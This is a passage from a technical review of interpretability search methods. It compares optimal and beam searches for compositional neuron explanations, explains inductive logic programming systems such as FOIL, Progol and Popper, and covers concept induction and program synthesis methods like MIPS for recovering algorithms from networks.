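2. For each concept and each way of continuing, it makes upper and lower estimates from the totals.
3. It sets a threshold at the highest lower estimate and discards every group whose upper estimate is below it.
4. It takes the group with the highest upper estimate. If that estimate came from totals, it recalculates it picture by picture and puts the group back in the queue.
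5. If the estimate is already the precise one and the formula can still grow, it adds every possible concept with every connective and estimates the resulting groups from totals.
6. If the formula is finished, it computes the exact IoU. It also uses the exact counts for parts of this formula to correct the estimates of other formulas that share those parts.
7. It raises the threshold whenever it finds a higher lower estimate, discards more groups, and repeats from step 4 until none are left.

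For ResNet-18 with Broden, the program made about 128 million estimates per neuron, under 1 percent of the number of formulas. It extended about 354,000 partial formulas. The corrections in step 6 typically updated 2,000 to 3,000 queue entries per neuron.

Lower estimates double the work for each group, but La Rosa and Gilpin found them essential because the program could not discard groups in bulk without them. They also found that using only totals made the queue orders of magnitude longer. Using only picture-by-picture estimates shortened it by roughly 50,000 entries per neuron, but the extra computing time cancelled out the gain.

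### What certainty costs

La Rosa and Gilpin timed four searches on 50 random ResNet-18 neurons, using formulas of up to three concepts and a width of five for the beam searches. They used three sets of labels. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 25 concepts, and their version of the scene dataset ADE20K has 847, with no overlapping labels in either. Broden has 1,198 concepts and many overlaps. The last column scales the Broden times up to a layer of 512 neurons, run one after another on a single graphics card.

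| Search | Cityscapes, seconds per neuron | ADE20K, seconds per neuron | Broden, seconds per neuron | Broden, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 | 34 days |
| Plain beam | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 | 35 days |
| Beam guided by the new estimates | 0.17 | 12 | 123 | 18 hours |
| Beam guided by MMESH | 10 | 38 | 102 | 15 hours |

Without overlaps, the optimal search was faster than plain beam search, because all the counts for a given formula were exact and the program had to score only one formula per neuron. With Broden, the two searches took about equally long on ResNet, but the optimal search was 4 percent slower on AlexNet and 17 percent slower on DenseNet.

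La Rosa and Gilpin say that the optimal search takes about as long as plain beam search and that guided beams are faster. Both guided beams return the same formulas as the plain one, and the optimal search takes about 50 times as long as the guided beams. On ResNet, the optimal search takes an extra month of computing and finds a better formula for about one neuron in fourteen. But each neuron can be searched separately, so a laboratory with 34 graphics cards could finish the layer in about a day.

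The time saved over exhaustive search is enormous but probably less than La Rosa and Gilpin suggest. They estimate that exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours at 0.005 seconds per formula. At that speed, checking the 15.4 billion formulas given by their equation would take about 21,000 hours, or two and a half years.

MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic) is the earlier method that La Rosa and colleagues developed to speed up beam search. Plain beam search is slow because it repeatedly multiplies matrices as large as the dataset, as La Rosa (2024) explains in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*. MMESH avoids most of these multiplications by recording, for each concept in each picture, the size of the concept's mask, its overlap with the neuron, the smallest rectangle that contains the mask and the largest rectangle that fits inside it.

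If the inner rectangles of two concepts overlap by 30 pixels, the mask of their AND must cover at least 30 pixels. If their outer rectangles overlap by at most 20 pixels, the mask of their OR must cover at least the combined size of the two masks minus 20 pixels. MMESH combines these minimum sizes with the largest possible overlap with the neuron, so its estimate of the IoU is never too low.

In a test on 100 neurons, plain beam search scored an average of 39,656 formulas per neuron. Estimates based on mask sizes alone reduced this to 23,602, and estimates that used the overlap with the neuron reduced it to 5,990. Adding the rectangles reduced it to 129. MMESH estimates only each candidate's current score, while the optimal algorithm also calculates an upper limit on the score each partial formula could reach when extended.

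The newer estimates can also guide a beam search, and they need no rectangles, so the data need not be images. They also increase search time less than MMESH does as formulas get longer. On ADE20K, raising the maximum length from 3 to 20 concepts increased the time per neuron from 0.62 to about 27 minutes with MMESH, but only from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes with the newer estimates.

### What the guarantee covers

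The guarantee holds only for a fixed set of concepts, the maximum length, the three connectives, the IoU score, the dataset and the range of activations that counts as firing. As in beam search, formulas grow by one new concept at a time, so the search space excludes formulas of the form "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", however many concepts the user allows. La Rosa and Gilpin list relaxing this rule as future work.

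They call the optimal formulas the ground truth that earlier algorithms approximate. This is correct for the search problem, but the formulas may not describe the neurons accurately. An optimal search removes search error but does not change the formula language, the score or the data.

Neuron 56 of ResNet shows how those other choices affect the description. Its optimal formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room". CLIP-Dissect, which gives a neuron the single concept that correlates best with its activation over whole pictures, labels it as an indoor scene in an inn. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the formula describes where in a picture the neuron fires, while CLIP-Dissect's label describes which pictures activate it. Proving that the formula is optimal for describing where the neuron fires does not show that it is the better description.

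### Where the search slows down

The optimal search is slowest on the neurons for which its answer is least useful. If no formula fits a neuron well, the threshold stays low and the program can discard few groups. It also has to examine many formulas closely because their scores are similar. La Rosa and Gilpin report this problem for neurons whose best IoU is below 0.04 and for those that get a default label such as a list of colours.

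Text causes a different difficulty, because many of the concepts that Mu and Andreas used for their language network apply to each pair of sentences. Few or no examples have only one label, so the program loses the counts it could combine exactly and has to rely on the wide limits for examples with several labels.

Longer formulas also make the search harder. The number of formulas grows exponentially with length, and the bounds become looser because the program assumes the best possible addition at every step. La Rosa and Gilpin observe that their search already behaves much like breadth-first search, which examines all the shorter formulas before any longer ones. They timed the optimal search only for formulas of up to three concepts, so it is unclear whether it could handle the ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas.

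One proposal is to combine the two kinds of search. A guided beam search would explain every neuron first, and the optimal search would then run only on neurons that seem interpretable. Alternatively, the program could start with the optimal search, switch to a beam search if the queue grew too long, and use the beam search's result to guide the rest of the optimal search.

The beam's score is a safe starting threshold because a formula has already achieved it, so the guarantee still holds for every neuron on which the optimal search finishes. An unfinished search would still limit how much better any other formula could be. If the best formula so far scored 0.050 and the highest remaining bound was 0.055, no formula in the space could score more than 0.005 higher. That may be all a researcher needs for neurons on which many formulas score similarly.

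### New concepts and other networks

An optimal search can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and labelling pixels by hand takes a lot of work. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets users supply any list of concepts, and a segmentation model, CAT-Seg, marks where each one occurs. Users can divide their concepts into sets, such as objects, parts and colours, and the model assigns every pixel to one concept from each set. A beam search guided by MMESH then looks for the best formula.

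One test used a network that identifies bird species, for which no suitable human labels were available. The mean IoU for each neuron's strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 when using a different set of pictures that people had already labelled. Some of the labels from that set, such as "pool table", were unrelated to birds. In a study with 100 participants, the new explanations scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and those from the other set scored 1.51.

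The automatic labels contain errors. On ADE20K, where human labels exist, explanations based on human labels and those based on automatic labels shared only 56 percent of their concepts for the strongest activations. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the segmentation model also often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. An optimal search over these labels would find the formula that best fits them, including the wrong ones.

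Users can also add a concept after looking at the results. One neuron had a formula with terms such as "trade name" and "brand name" and an IoU of 0.093. Adding concepts for shops and shop windows gave a better match. La Rosa and Gilpin say that an unsuitable addition does no harm, because the search will discard it. An optimal search would guarantee this if the other masks stayed the same. A beam search might keep the new concept at the first step and drop one needed later. The other masks can also change, since each pixel gets only one concept from a set and the new concept may take pixels from the old ones.

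Combining automatic labels with the optimal search could be slow. With a single set of concepts, labels never overlap, as in ADE20K, where the optimal search took about 90 seconds per neuron. But with two or more sets, every pixel has several labels, so the counts are not exact anywhere, which is also the difficulty with text.

Many recent image networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review of the field, explains that it is harder to tie a concept to a location in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, because transformers spread information across the network and let every part of the picture influence every other part. The optimal algorithm needs only yes-or-no masks for the neuron and the concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin expect it to work without changes once researchers have a sound way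 to map a transformer's activations onto the picture. Their presentation includes results for EfficientViT, a vision transformer, but lists better set-ups for such cases as future work.

The review describes another approach, NeSyViT, which uses a trained layer to extract concepts from a vision transformer. Training pushes each of the layer's outputs towards 0 or 1 and penalizes having many of them active at once. A rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, then turns these outputs into a set of logical rules. The hypothesis space therefore consists of whole logic programs instead of single formulas.

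## Inductive logic programming: complete and incomplete search

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that took shape in the early 1990s and learns logic programs from examples. Given background facts, positive examples and negative examples, an ILP system searches for a set of rules that, together with the facts, covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. ILP researchers have proved results about which rules a search can miss and under what conditions it misses none.

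To explain a neuron this way, the background facts could list the objects in each picture and their colours. The positive examples would be pictures on which the neuron fires, and the negative examples would be pictures on which it doesn't. One possible rule is

fires(P) ← contains(P, X), red(X)

This means that the neuron fires on a picture P if P contains some object X and X is red. The variables P and X can stand for any picture and any object. The formulas in the previous sections have no variables and describe one pixel at a time, so they can't express a relation between objects, such as a cup standing on a table.

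### When the first step doesn't pay

FOIL, which Quinlan introduced in 1990, is a greedy rule learner. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers everything. It adds one condition at a time until the rule covers no negative examples, sets aside the positive examples that the rule covers, and starts another rule for the rest. At each step it picks the condition with the highest gain:

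gain = t × [log₂(p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases covered before adding the condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers covered afterwards, and t is the number of earlier positive cases still covered. A condition has a high gain if it keeps many positive cases and raises their share of the covered cases.

Suppose a neuron fires on pictures that contain something red, and FOIL has these eight pictures to learn from.

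| Picture | Neuron fires | Indoors | Daylight | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Red cup, blue chair |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Red lamp, green plant |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Red book, white table |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Red car, grey wall |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | White cup, blue chair |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Grey car, green tree |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | White van, grey wall |
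| 8 | No | No | No | Blue car, green tree |

The correct rule must include "contains(P, X)" before "red(X)", because otherwise nothing links X to the picture. But every picture contains two objects, so "contains(P, X)" excludes no pictures and has a gain of 0. "Indoors" covers three positive pictures and one negative, for a gain of 3 × [log₂(3/4) − log₂(1/2)], or about 1.75. FOIL therefore adds "indoors" and then "daylight", and the resulting rule covers pictures 1 and 2 and no negative ones.

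For pictures 3 and 4, the best first condition is "not daylight", which also covers pictures 5 and 8. No further condition has a positive gain, so FOIL stops without a second rule. Its only rule, that the neuron fires on indoor scenes in daylight, is wrong and covers only half of the positive pictures. Trying pairs of conditions would have led directly to the right rule.

Later versions of FOIL can add a linking condition with no gain if the condition gives each example exactly one new object. That wouldn't help here, because each picture has two.

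*Inverse Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 1995) describes the same problem in Cigol, an earlier system that learned by running logical deduction backwards. Cigol accepted a step only if it made the examples and rules shorter to write down. Learning the rule A × B = (A − 1) × B + B takes several steps, and only the last one shortens anything, so Cigol would reject the earlier ones.

### Progol and the rules it can't reach

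Muggleton's Progol starts from a single positive example. It collects every condition that the background facts make true of that example, within limits set by the user, and replaces the particular objects with variables. The result is the *most specific clause*. For picture 3, it might be

fires(P) ← indoors(P), contains(P, X), red(X), book(X), contains(P, Y), white(Y), table(Y)

Progol then searches from the empty rule towards this one, using only conditions that match the list. It never tries "green" or "car", because picture 3 contains nothing green and no car. FOIL's search has no such lower limit.

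The user sets the limits with *mode declarations*, which list the permitted conditions and mark the inputs and outputs of each. Muggleton proves that the most specific clause has at most (r|M|j⁺j⁻)^(ij⁺) conditions. |M| is the number of declarations, r is the largest number of answers Progol will take from one condition, and j⁺ and j⁻ are the largest numbers of inputs and outputs in a condition. The depth limit, i, is the largest number of links allowed between a new object and the original example. With five declarations, each allowing two answers, one input and one output, the bound is 100 conditions at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 3. Muggleton reports that the clause usually has fewer than 100 conditions when there are fewer than ten declarations.

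The most specific clause can greatly reduce the number of rules to search. Muggleton's (2018) lecture slides, *Inverting Entailment and Progol*, give figures for a task about which chemical compounds cause mutations. There were 35 million possible rules with at most three conditions about atoms and bonds. The most specific clause had 26 conditions on average, which reduced the number of possible rules to about 2,500.

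Progol searches this smaller space with admissible bounds, the same principle that La Rosa and Gilpin apply to formulas, but it builds a program one rule at a time. Cropper and Morel (2020) point out in *Learning programs by learning from failures* that Progol is not guaranteed to find the smallest program, and that systems of this type tend to learn rules that are too specific.

Progol can also miss a correct rule however long it runs. Suppose the background knowledge is that 0 is even and that the number after any odd number is even, and the only example is that 3 is odd. A good explanation is that the number after any even number is odd. With this rule, 0 is even, so 1 is odd, so 2 is even, so 3 is odd.

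This argument uses the new rule twice. Progol builds the most specific clause before it has the new rule, so the only number it can prove even at that point is 0. To cover the example in one step, the rule would need the fact that 2 is even. The clause doesn't contain that fact, so Progol's search never reaches the rule.

Muggleton (1998), in *Completing Inverse Entailment*, credits Yamamoto with proving that *inverse entailment*, Progol's inference method, can derive a rule from an example if and only if the rule *subsumes* the example relative to the background knowledge. Roughly, one use of the rule must be enough to produce the example. A valid explanation only has to *entail* the example, which allows the rule to be used any number of times.

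Muggleton fixes this by enlarging the set of conditions from which Progol builds rules. He proves that the larger set makes the method complete for theories made of Horn clauses, the type of rule used here. However, the search then has far more conditions to combine. For rules without function symbols, the enlarged set has at most p(c + 1)ᵏ members, where p is the number of predicates (properties and relations), c is the number of named objects and k is the largest number of objects that one predicate relates. With ten predicates, 20 objects and k = 2, the maximum is 4,410.

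A proof about an inference rule also doesn't guarantee that a program implements it fully. In *HAIL*, Ray found that Progol5, a later version of Progol, misses some rules that its own inference method allows. These are all search errors, because the hypothesis language can express the missing rules and those rules explain the examples.

### Where the score stops guiding the search

Rules with variables are also harder to test. To check whether a rule covers a picture, the program must find objects that satisfy all its conditions at once. Suppose each picture has ten objects, a rule has four variables, and each condition relates two objects and holds for one pair in ten. There are 10⁴ ways to assign objects to the variables, and on average about 10⁴ × 0.1ᵐ of them satisfy m conditions. With two conditions, about 100 assignments work, so the rule covers nearly every picture. With six, the average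 is 0.01, so the rule covers at most about one picture in 100.

Coverage therefore drops from almost all examples to almost none within a few added conditions. This change is called a *phase transition*. *On the Connection Between the Phase Transition of the Covering Test* (2008) explains that a rule's score depends on how many examples it covers, so the score is nearly flat on either side of the transition. A search must cross these plateaus without guidance from the score. In the FOIL example, adding "contains(P, X)" is a plateau of one step.

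Researchers have tested how much this matters by giving rule learners artificial problems with known answers. *Analyzing Relational Learning in the Phase Transition Framework* (2000) reports tests of FOIL and other learners on several hundred such problems. All the learners systematically failed to identify the target rule for problems in a "failure region". Their searches also moved towards the phase transition, whatever the target rule or search strategy. In *Relational Learning as Search in a Critical Region*, Botta, Giordana and colleagues (2003) ran three learners on a wide range of artificial problems and found that the transition severely affected the chance of success and the amount of computation needed.

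These experiments are evidence against relying on coverage scores, but they don't prove that every search will fail. A well-chosen example can guide the search in ways the score doesn't. For instance, if a negative picture differs from a positive one in a single fact, that fact probably matters. The artificial problems may also be harder or easier than real ones, where relations between objects are far from random.

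Pixel formulas avoid this difficulty because checking one only requires looking up the labels at each pixel. The difficulty would arise if researchers described neurons in terms of several objects and the relations between them, which is a natural way to close some language gaps.

### Popper

Popper, the system that Cropper and Morel introduced, uses its failures to narrow the search. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. It repeats three steps:

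1. **Generate.** A constraint solver proposes a program that obeys all the constraints so far, starting with the smallest programs.
2. **Test.** The program runs on the positive and negative examples.
3. **Constrain.** If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude other programs bound to fail for the same reason.

A program that covers a negative example is too general. Adding rules or removing conditions can only make it cover more, so every program made this way also covers that example. A program that misses a positive example is too specific, and it will still miss that example if conditions are added to its rules, since they can only make it cover less. One test can therefore rule out a family of programs. La Rosa and Gilpin's bounds for AND use similar reasoning.

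Cropper and Morel illustrate this with nine candidate programs for finding the last letter of a word. A correct program should return "a" for "laura" and "e" for "penelope" (the positive examples), but not "m" for "emma" or "e" for "james" (the negative examples).

Popper first tries "the first letter", which is wrong for both positive examples. It excludes two programs that add conditions to this rule. It also excludes one that combines it with other rules, because a rule that covers no positive example only makes the program longer. It then tries "the second letter". This fits both positive examples but wrongly gives "m" for "emma", so Popper excludes two programs that combine this rule with another. Next it tries "the first letter of the reversed word", which passes. It has tested three of the nine programs.

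"Emma" is the only example that distinguishes the rule about the second letter from the rule about the last letter. Without it, both rules would fit the data. They are the same length, so this evidence gap could lead Popper to return the wrong one.

### What Popper guarantees

Cropper and Morel prove that Popper returns a solution if the hypothesis space contains one, and that the solution is as small as possible. A solution must cover every positive example and no negative ones, and its size is the number of conditions plus the number of rule heads. Popper is therefore complete, and it is optimal when programs are scored by size.

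The proof has three parts. The solver can generate every program that the user's declarations allow. The constraints never remove a smallest solution. Popper tests programs in order of size, so it can't return a larger solution while a smaller one remains.

The constraint on useless rules is safe only when rules don't depend on each other. Otherwise, it can remove larger solutions. For example, the rule "in a one-letter word, the last letter is the first letter" covers neither "laura" nor "penelope", but a recursive program that removes letters from the front needs this rule to stop when one letter remains. Popper therefore doesn't apply the constraint to recursive programs.

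For the guarantee to hold, the user must also limit the number of variables, conditions and rules to keep the search space finite, and every candidate program must finish running. No general method can check whether an arbitrary program will finish, so Popper stops slow programs and treats them as failures. In one set of experiments, it allowed 0.1 seconds per example and would have rejected a correct program that needed longer.

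Even a finite space can be huge. Let H and B be the numbers of predicates allowed in the head and the body of a rule, v the number of variables, and a the largest number of variables in one predicate. With up to m conditions in a rule, the number of possible rules is at most

R = H·vᵃ · Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ C(B·vᵃ, i)

where C(x, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from x. A program with up to n rules can then take Σⱼ₌₁ⁿ C(R, j) forms. With one head predicate, four body predicates, three variables, a = 2 and at most three conditions, there are about 70,000 possible rules. Allowing two rules gives about 2.5 billion programs.

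Cropper and Morel tested how much the constraints helped by comparing Popper with a version that excluded only the exact program that had failed. Each system had one minute to learn which buttons a player must press to win, from 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The simpler version could learn rules involving up to three buttons when there were 20 to choose from, but only one when there were 200. Popper learned ten-button rules in both cases, although the 200-button space had about 10¹⁶ rules.

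This problem suits Popper unusually well because an unnecessary button is almost certain to be missing from at least one of the 200 positive examples. When Popper tests a rule with just that button, the rule is too specific, so Popper excludes every rule that includes it. Testing all 20 buttons individually leaves only the 1,023 combinations of the ten correct ones.

The same efficiency makes Popper vulnerable to noise, which the 2020 system couldn't handle. If one of the 200 positive examples wrongly left out a necessary button, Popper would exclude every rule that required that button, including the right one.

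This is a serious obstacle to using Popper on neurons. Even the optimal formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin found match their neurons only loosely, so none would count as a solution. If partial matches were accepted instead, a single wrong example would no longer rule out a program and its relatives. The search would need lower bounds on the number of errors in each family of programs, similar to the bounds on IoU in the previous section.

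### Shrinking the space further

Popper's constraints treat a failed program as a whole. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (Morel and Cropper, 2021) extends the system to find the part responsible for the failure. Suppose a program for removing the last item of a list requires the list to be empty and then takes all but its first item. It fails on the list [1, 2] because that list isn't empty. The original Popper excludes programs that add further conditions to the whole rule. The extended version can exclude every program that adds conditions to "the list is empty", whether or not the program also takes all but the first item.

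They prove that constraints from a smaller failing part can always exclude some programs that constraints from the whole program don't. Finding these parts takes extra computation, and the solver has more constraints to process, so excluding more programs doesn't guarantee a faster search. But in their experiments, explaining failures could drastically reduce learning times.

*Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a more recent method that removes rules before the search begins. It uses the background knowledge to find rules that can't be part of an optimal program, whatever the program is meant to learn. For example, if every cup in the data is also a container, a rule that requires X to be both has a redundant condition. Dropping that condition gives a shorter rule that covers the same cases, so the longer rule can't be optimal. An optimal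 program here is one that minimizes a cost function, such as the combined length of the program and a description of its errors, so the method also applies to noisy data.

This could suit neuron labelling particularly well. Researchers often use the same labelled pictures for thousands of neurons, so they could remove the redundant rules once and reuse the smaller search space for every neuron. The reduction would depend on how many labels imply or exclude one another.

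### Concept induction for hidden neurons

A related method, *concept induction*, has been used on neural networks. It learns expressions in description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and the relations between them. Given positive examples P, negative examples N and a knowledge base K, it looks for a class such that K implies that every member of P belongs to it, but does not imply that any member of N does. If no class separates P from N perfectly, it ranks classes by accuracy.

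*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes earlier work by Dalal, Hitzler and colleagues. They used pictures that strongly activated a neuron as positive examples and pictures that weakly activated it as negative ones. The background knowledge linked the objects annotated in each picture to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The hierarchy lets the program generalize. If a neuron responds to cars and buses, for example, the program can return "vehicle" even if nobody attached that label to the pictures.

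The choice of search matters because there are so many classes. DL-Learner, an established system for concept induction, refines a class step by step and is slow because it repeatedly calls a logical reasoner to check which examples belong to the class. Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals (ECII) is faster but searches a more restricted space. A class outside that space is a language gap for ECII, even if description logic can express it.

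The researchers then retrieved new pictures of each proposed concept and checked whether the neuron responded to them. The method produced meaningful labels for neurons in the last dense layer of a network that classifies scenes.

In the November 2026 study, Dalal and colleagues extend the method to three depths in four image networks. The networks had learned to classify crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases, but could sometimes do so from small patches containing little or none of the plant. On one dataset with two classes, they classified 91 percent of 20-by-20-pixel patches correctly. The researchers wanted to know which visual properties of such patches the neurons respond to.

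They described each patch with 338 measurements of properties such as edges, texture and shape, grouped into 13 families. They divided each measurement into ranges to create classes that a logic program could use. DL-Learner then searched for a class that separated patches on which a neuron's activation was at least 80 percent of its maximum from those on which it was above zero but at most 20 percent. Each run was limited to 60 seconds and kept only the most accurate class. Running all 105,000 cases one after another would take up to 73 days.

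They tested the results on the 30 percent of pictures kept out of the search. A label passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on matching patches and the difference was at least medium-sized by a standard measure.

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| All combinations of neuron and measurement family | 105,000 |
| Search returned a class | 77,027 |
| Class specified usable ranges | 60,941 |
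| Enough new pictures to test it | 48,013 |
| Difference statistically significant | 22,332 |
| Difference also large enough | 13,164 |

If none of the labels were right, about 2,400 of the 48,013 tests would still be significant by chance, so most of the successes are probably real. Of the labels tested, 27 percent passed, which is 13 percent of all cases. In nearly 28,000 cases the search returned nothing, perhaps because no suitable class existed or because DL-Learner needed more than a minute to find it.

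For Zernike moments, a family of shape measurements, all 7,759 runs that returned a class gave "Thing", which includes everything. A search that moves from general to specific usually starts with this class, so the searches may have run out of time before finding anything better. Zernike moments are also the largest family, with 72 measurements, and larger families tended to have lower success rates. The next two largest, with 48 and 34 measurements, had rates of 12 and 9 percent, while two of the smallest, with seven and six, had rates of 61 and 49 percent. Edge measurements were an exception, with the highest success rate despite having 28 measurements. Rerunning a sample of the failures with a longer time limit would help show whether the search or the measurements caused the failures.

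The hypothesis space was also smaller than one would expect from the number of measurements. Each run used measurements from a single family, so no label could combine, for example, strong edges with coarse texture. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families were worth testing at each depth, and they had no way to discover the mistake if it wrongly advised skipping one.

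This affects the study's main finding, that labels passed more often in middle layers (40 percent on average) than in deep ones (12 percent). Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters (which measure texture), only in middle layers. This choice doesn't entirely explain the trend, because they tested a third family, Tamura texture, at all three depths, and its success rate fell from 55 to 47 to 34 percent. Deep neurons may respond to more abstract properties that these measurements can't capture.

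The networks that relied most on background patches didn't have the most neurons with confirmed labels. The highest success rate, 41 percent, was for sugarcane diseases, where the networks did only moderately better than chance on the patches. For cassava diseases, where the networks relied more heavily on the patches, the rate was 19 percent. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the background. The cassava networks were using something in the patches, but the method didn't identify it for most of the neurons and properties tested.

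## Program synthesis: recovering an algorithm from a network

The rules in the previous section describe when a neuron fires, but a network may reach its answer in several steps, such as adding two digits and carrying one. A program is a natural way to describe these steps. *Program synthesis* is the search for a program that meets a specification, usually a logical formula or a list of inputs and their required outputs.

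When the target is a trained network, the specification can require the program to give the same outputs as the network, to compute intermediate values that match values inside the network, or both.

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so identifying a network's algorithm can require looking inside it. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks the pair with a single rule, while the other checks the previous letter and the current letter separately and combines the results. A compiler turns each program into the weights of a transformer. The two transformers produce identical outputs on all 30 strings of "a" and "b" with up to four letters.

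### How fast programs multiply

A tiny language might have only the variable x, the number 1, addition and multiplication. An expression with n operators has n + 1 places for x or 1. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to fill those places, 2ⁿ ways to choose the operators, and Cₙ ways to place the brackets, where Cₙ is the Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on from n = 0). The language therefore has Cₙ × 2²ⁿ⁺¹ expressions with n operators, which is about 35 billion when n = 10.

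Most of these expressions are duplicates. For example, x × 1 is the same function as x.

| Operators | Expressions | Functions not available with fewer operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 640 | 19 |

*Bottom-up search* takes advantage of this by storing only one program for each distinct set of outputs on the test inputs. It starts with the shortest programs and builds longer ones from those it has stored. In this language, it would store 33 programs instead of 714. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) reports a similar reduction for another small language, from several thousand expressions to a few dozen distinct behaviours.

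Merging never removes all the programs that are correct on the given test inputs. *EcoSearch* (2024) explains that a program's output depends only on the outputs of its parts, so the search can replace any part with an equivalent one that ranks at least as high. But the number of distinct behaviours grows quickly. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) describes a string-editing problem whose shortest solution has a height of only three. The search could have to generate up to 30 million programs to reach it, and had not found it after 20 minutes.

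Merging programs that give the same outputs can discard the right program if there are too few test inputs. Suppose a network computes x² + 1 and the only test input is 2. Both x + x and x × x give 4, so the search keeps whichever it tries first, say x + x. It then returns x + x + 1, which matches the network's output of 5. But on the input 3, this program gives 7 and the network gives 10.

This starts as an evidence gap, because the only test input doesn't distinguish the two programs. It becomes a search error if someone adds the input 3 and continues the search from the stored programs. The search has already discarded x × x and now builds only longer programs, so it won't try x × x again unless it starts over.

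A search can also discard unfinished programs. In an example from *Automating Pruning in Top-Down Enumeration for Program Synthesis Problems with Monotonic Semantics* (2024), a partial program sets x to 0 and then assigns an unknown value to y. If the specification requires x to end up as 7, no value of y can satisfy it, so the search can skip every completion of that program.

### Counterexamples and smaller parts

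*Counterexample-guided synthesis* adds test inputs during the search. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes two alternating phases. A synthesizer finds a program that fits the current examples, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails. In the example above, the synthesizer proposes x + x + 1 and the verifier returns the input 3. The synthesizer then searches again with both inputs and finds x × x + 1. Popper also learns from failed programs, but all its examples are fixed at the start.

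If there are finitely many candidates, this loop must end, because each counterexample excludes at least one. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) relates the speed of convergence to the *teaching dimension*, the number of well-chosen examples sufficient to identify any program in the set.

A recovered program is only as reliable as the verifier that checks it against the network. Proving that the two agree on every input is hard, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that verification and proof techniques are difficult to scale to modern transformers. Testing a sample of inputs is easier, but it can miss rare inputs on which the program and the network disagree.

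The third way to shorten the search is to split the task. Adding binary numbers requires one formula for the output digit and another for the carry. If there are 1,000 candidates for each, there are a million pairs, but searching for the formulas separately takes at most 2,000 tries. A separate search requires the carry value at every step, which the network's outputs don't include but its internal states may.

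### Turning recurrent networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used internal states in this way. Their method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), turns a recurrent network into a Python program. The network reads a list one item at a time and updates a hidden state h:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs. If the update function f is linear, with a matrix W acting on the previous hidden state h, MIPS can replace h with Ah for any invertible matrix A by replacing W with AWA⁻¹ and adjusting the other weights to match. A good choice of A turns many weights into zeros or other whole numbers. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step has constants such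 as 190 and 480. After simplification, the program stores five numbers and adds them.

Next, MIPS converts the hidden states into bits or integers. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. The clusters aren't labelled with the pairs of bits they stand for, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With b bits there are (2ᵇ)! assignments, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why MIPS could extract the parity of the last three bits, which needs eight states, but not the parity of the last four, which needs 16.

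For integers, MIPS looks for regular spacing. The gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The network is now a lookup table, and MIPS fits a formula to each part of it separately. For bits, it can always write the table as a logical formula, and it looks for a shorter one when the order of the inputs doesn't matter. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then every formula of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. With two variables and no constants, there are about 65,000 such formulas, and each extra symbol multiplies that number by roughly ten.

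MIPS searches through network sizes, bit assignments and formulas, and the limits on these searches affect what it can recover, although Michaud and colleagues call it search-free because training the network finds the algorithm.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. A task counted as solved only if the solution was correct on every test case. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so each MIPS failure was a failure to extract the program.

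Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. The first is that some networks are too noisy or nonlinear, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. This happened with the task |a| − |b|, the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. The formula takes only five symbols, so the search could probably reach it, but MIPS rejects it because it doesn't fit the table exactly. This is a scoring error, and a person reading the same table could still see the formula.

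Other networks use continuous values, which MIPS's language can't represent. MIPS failed the three tasks of finding the most common number for this reason. Formulas that need more than six symbols are also outside its hypothesis space. It is less clear why MIPS failed at addition modulo 4 to 8, since it solved addition modulo 3 and its language includes a remainder operation.

### Transformers designed to be readable

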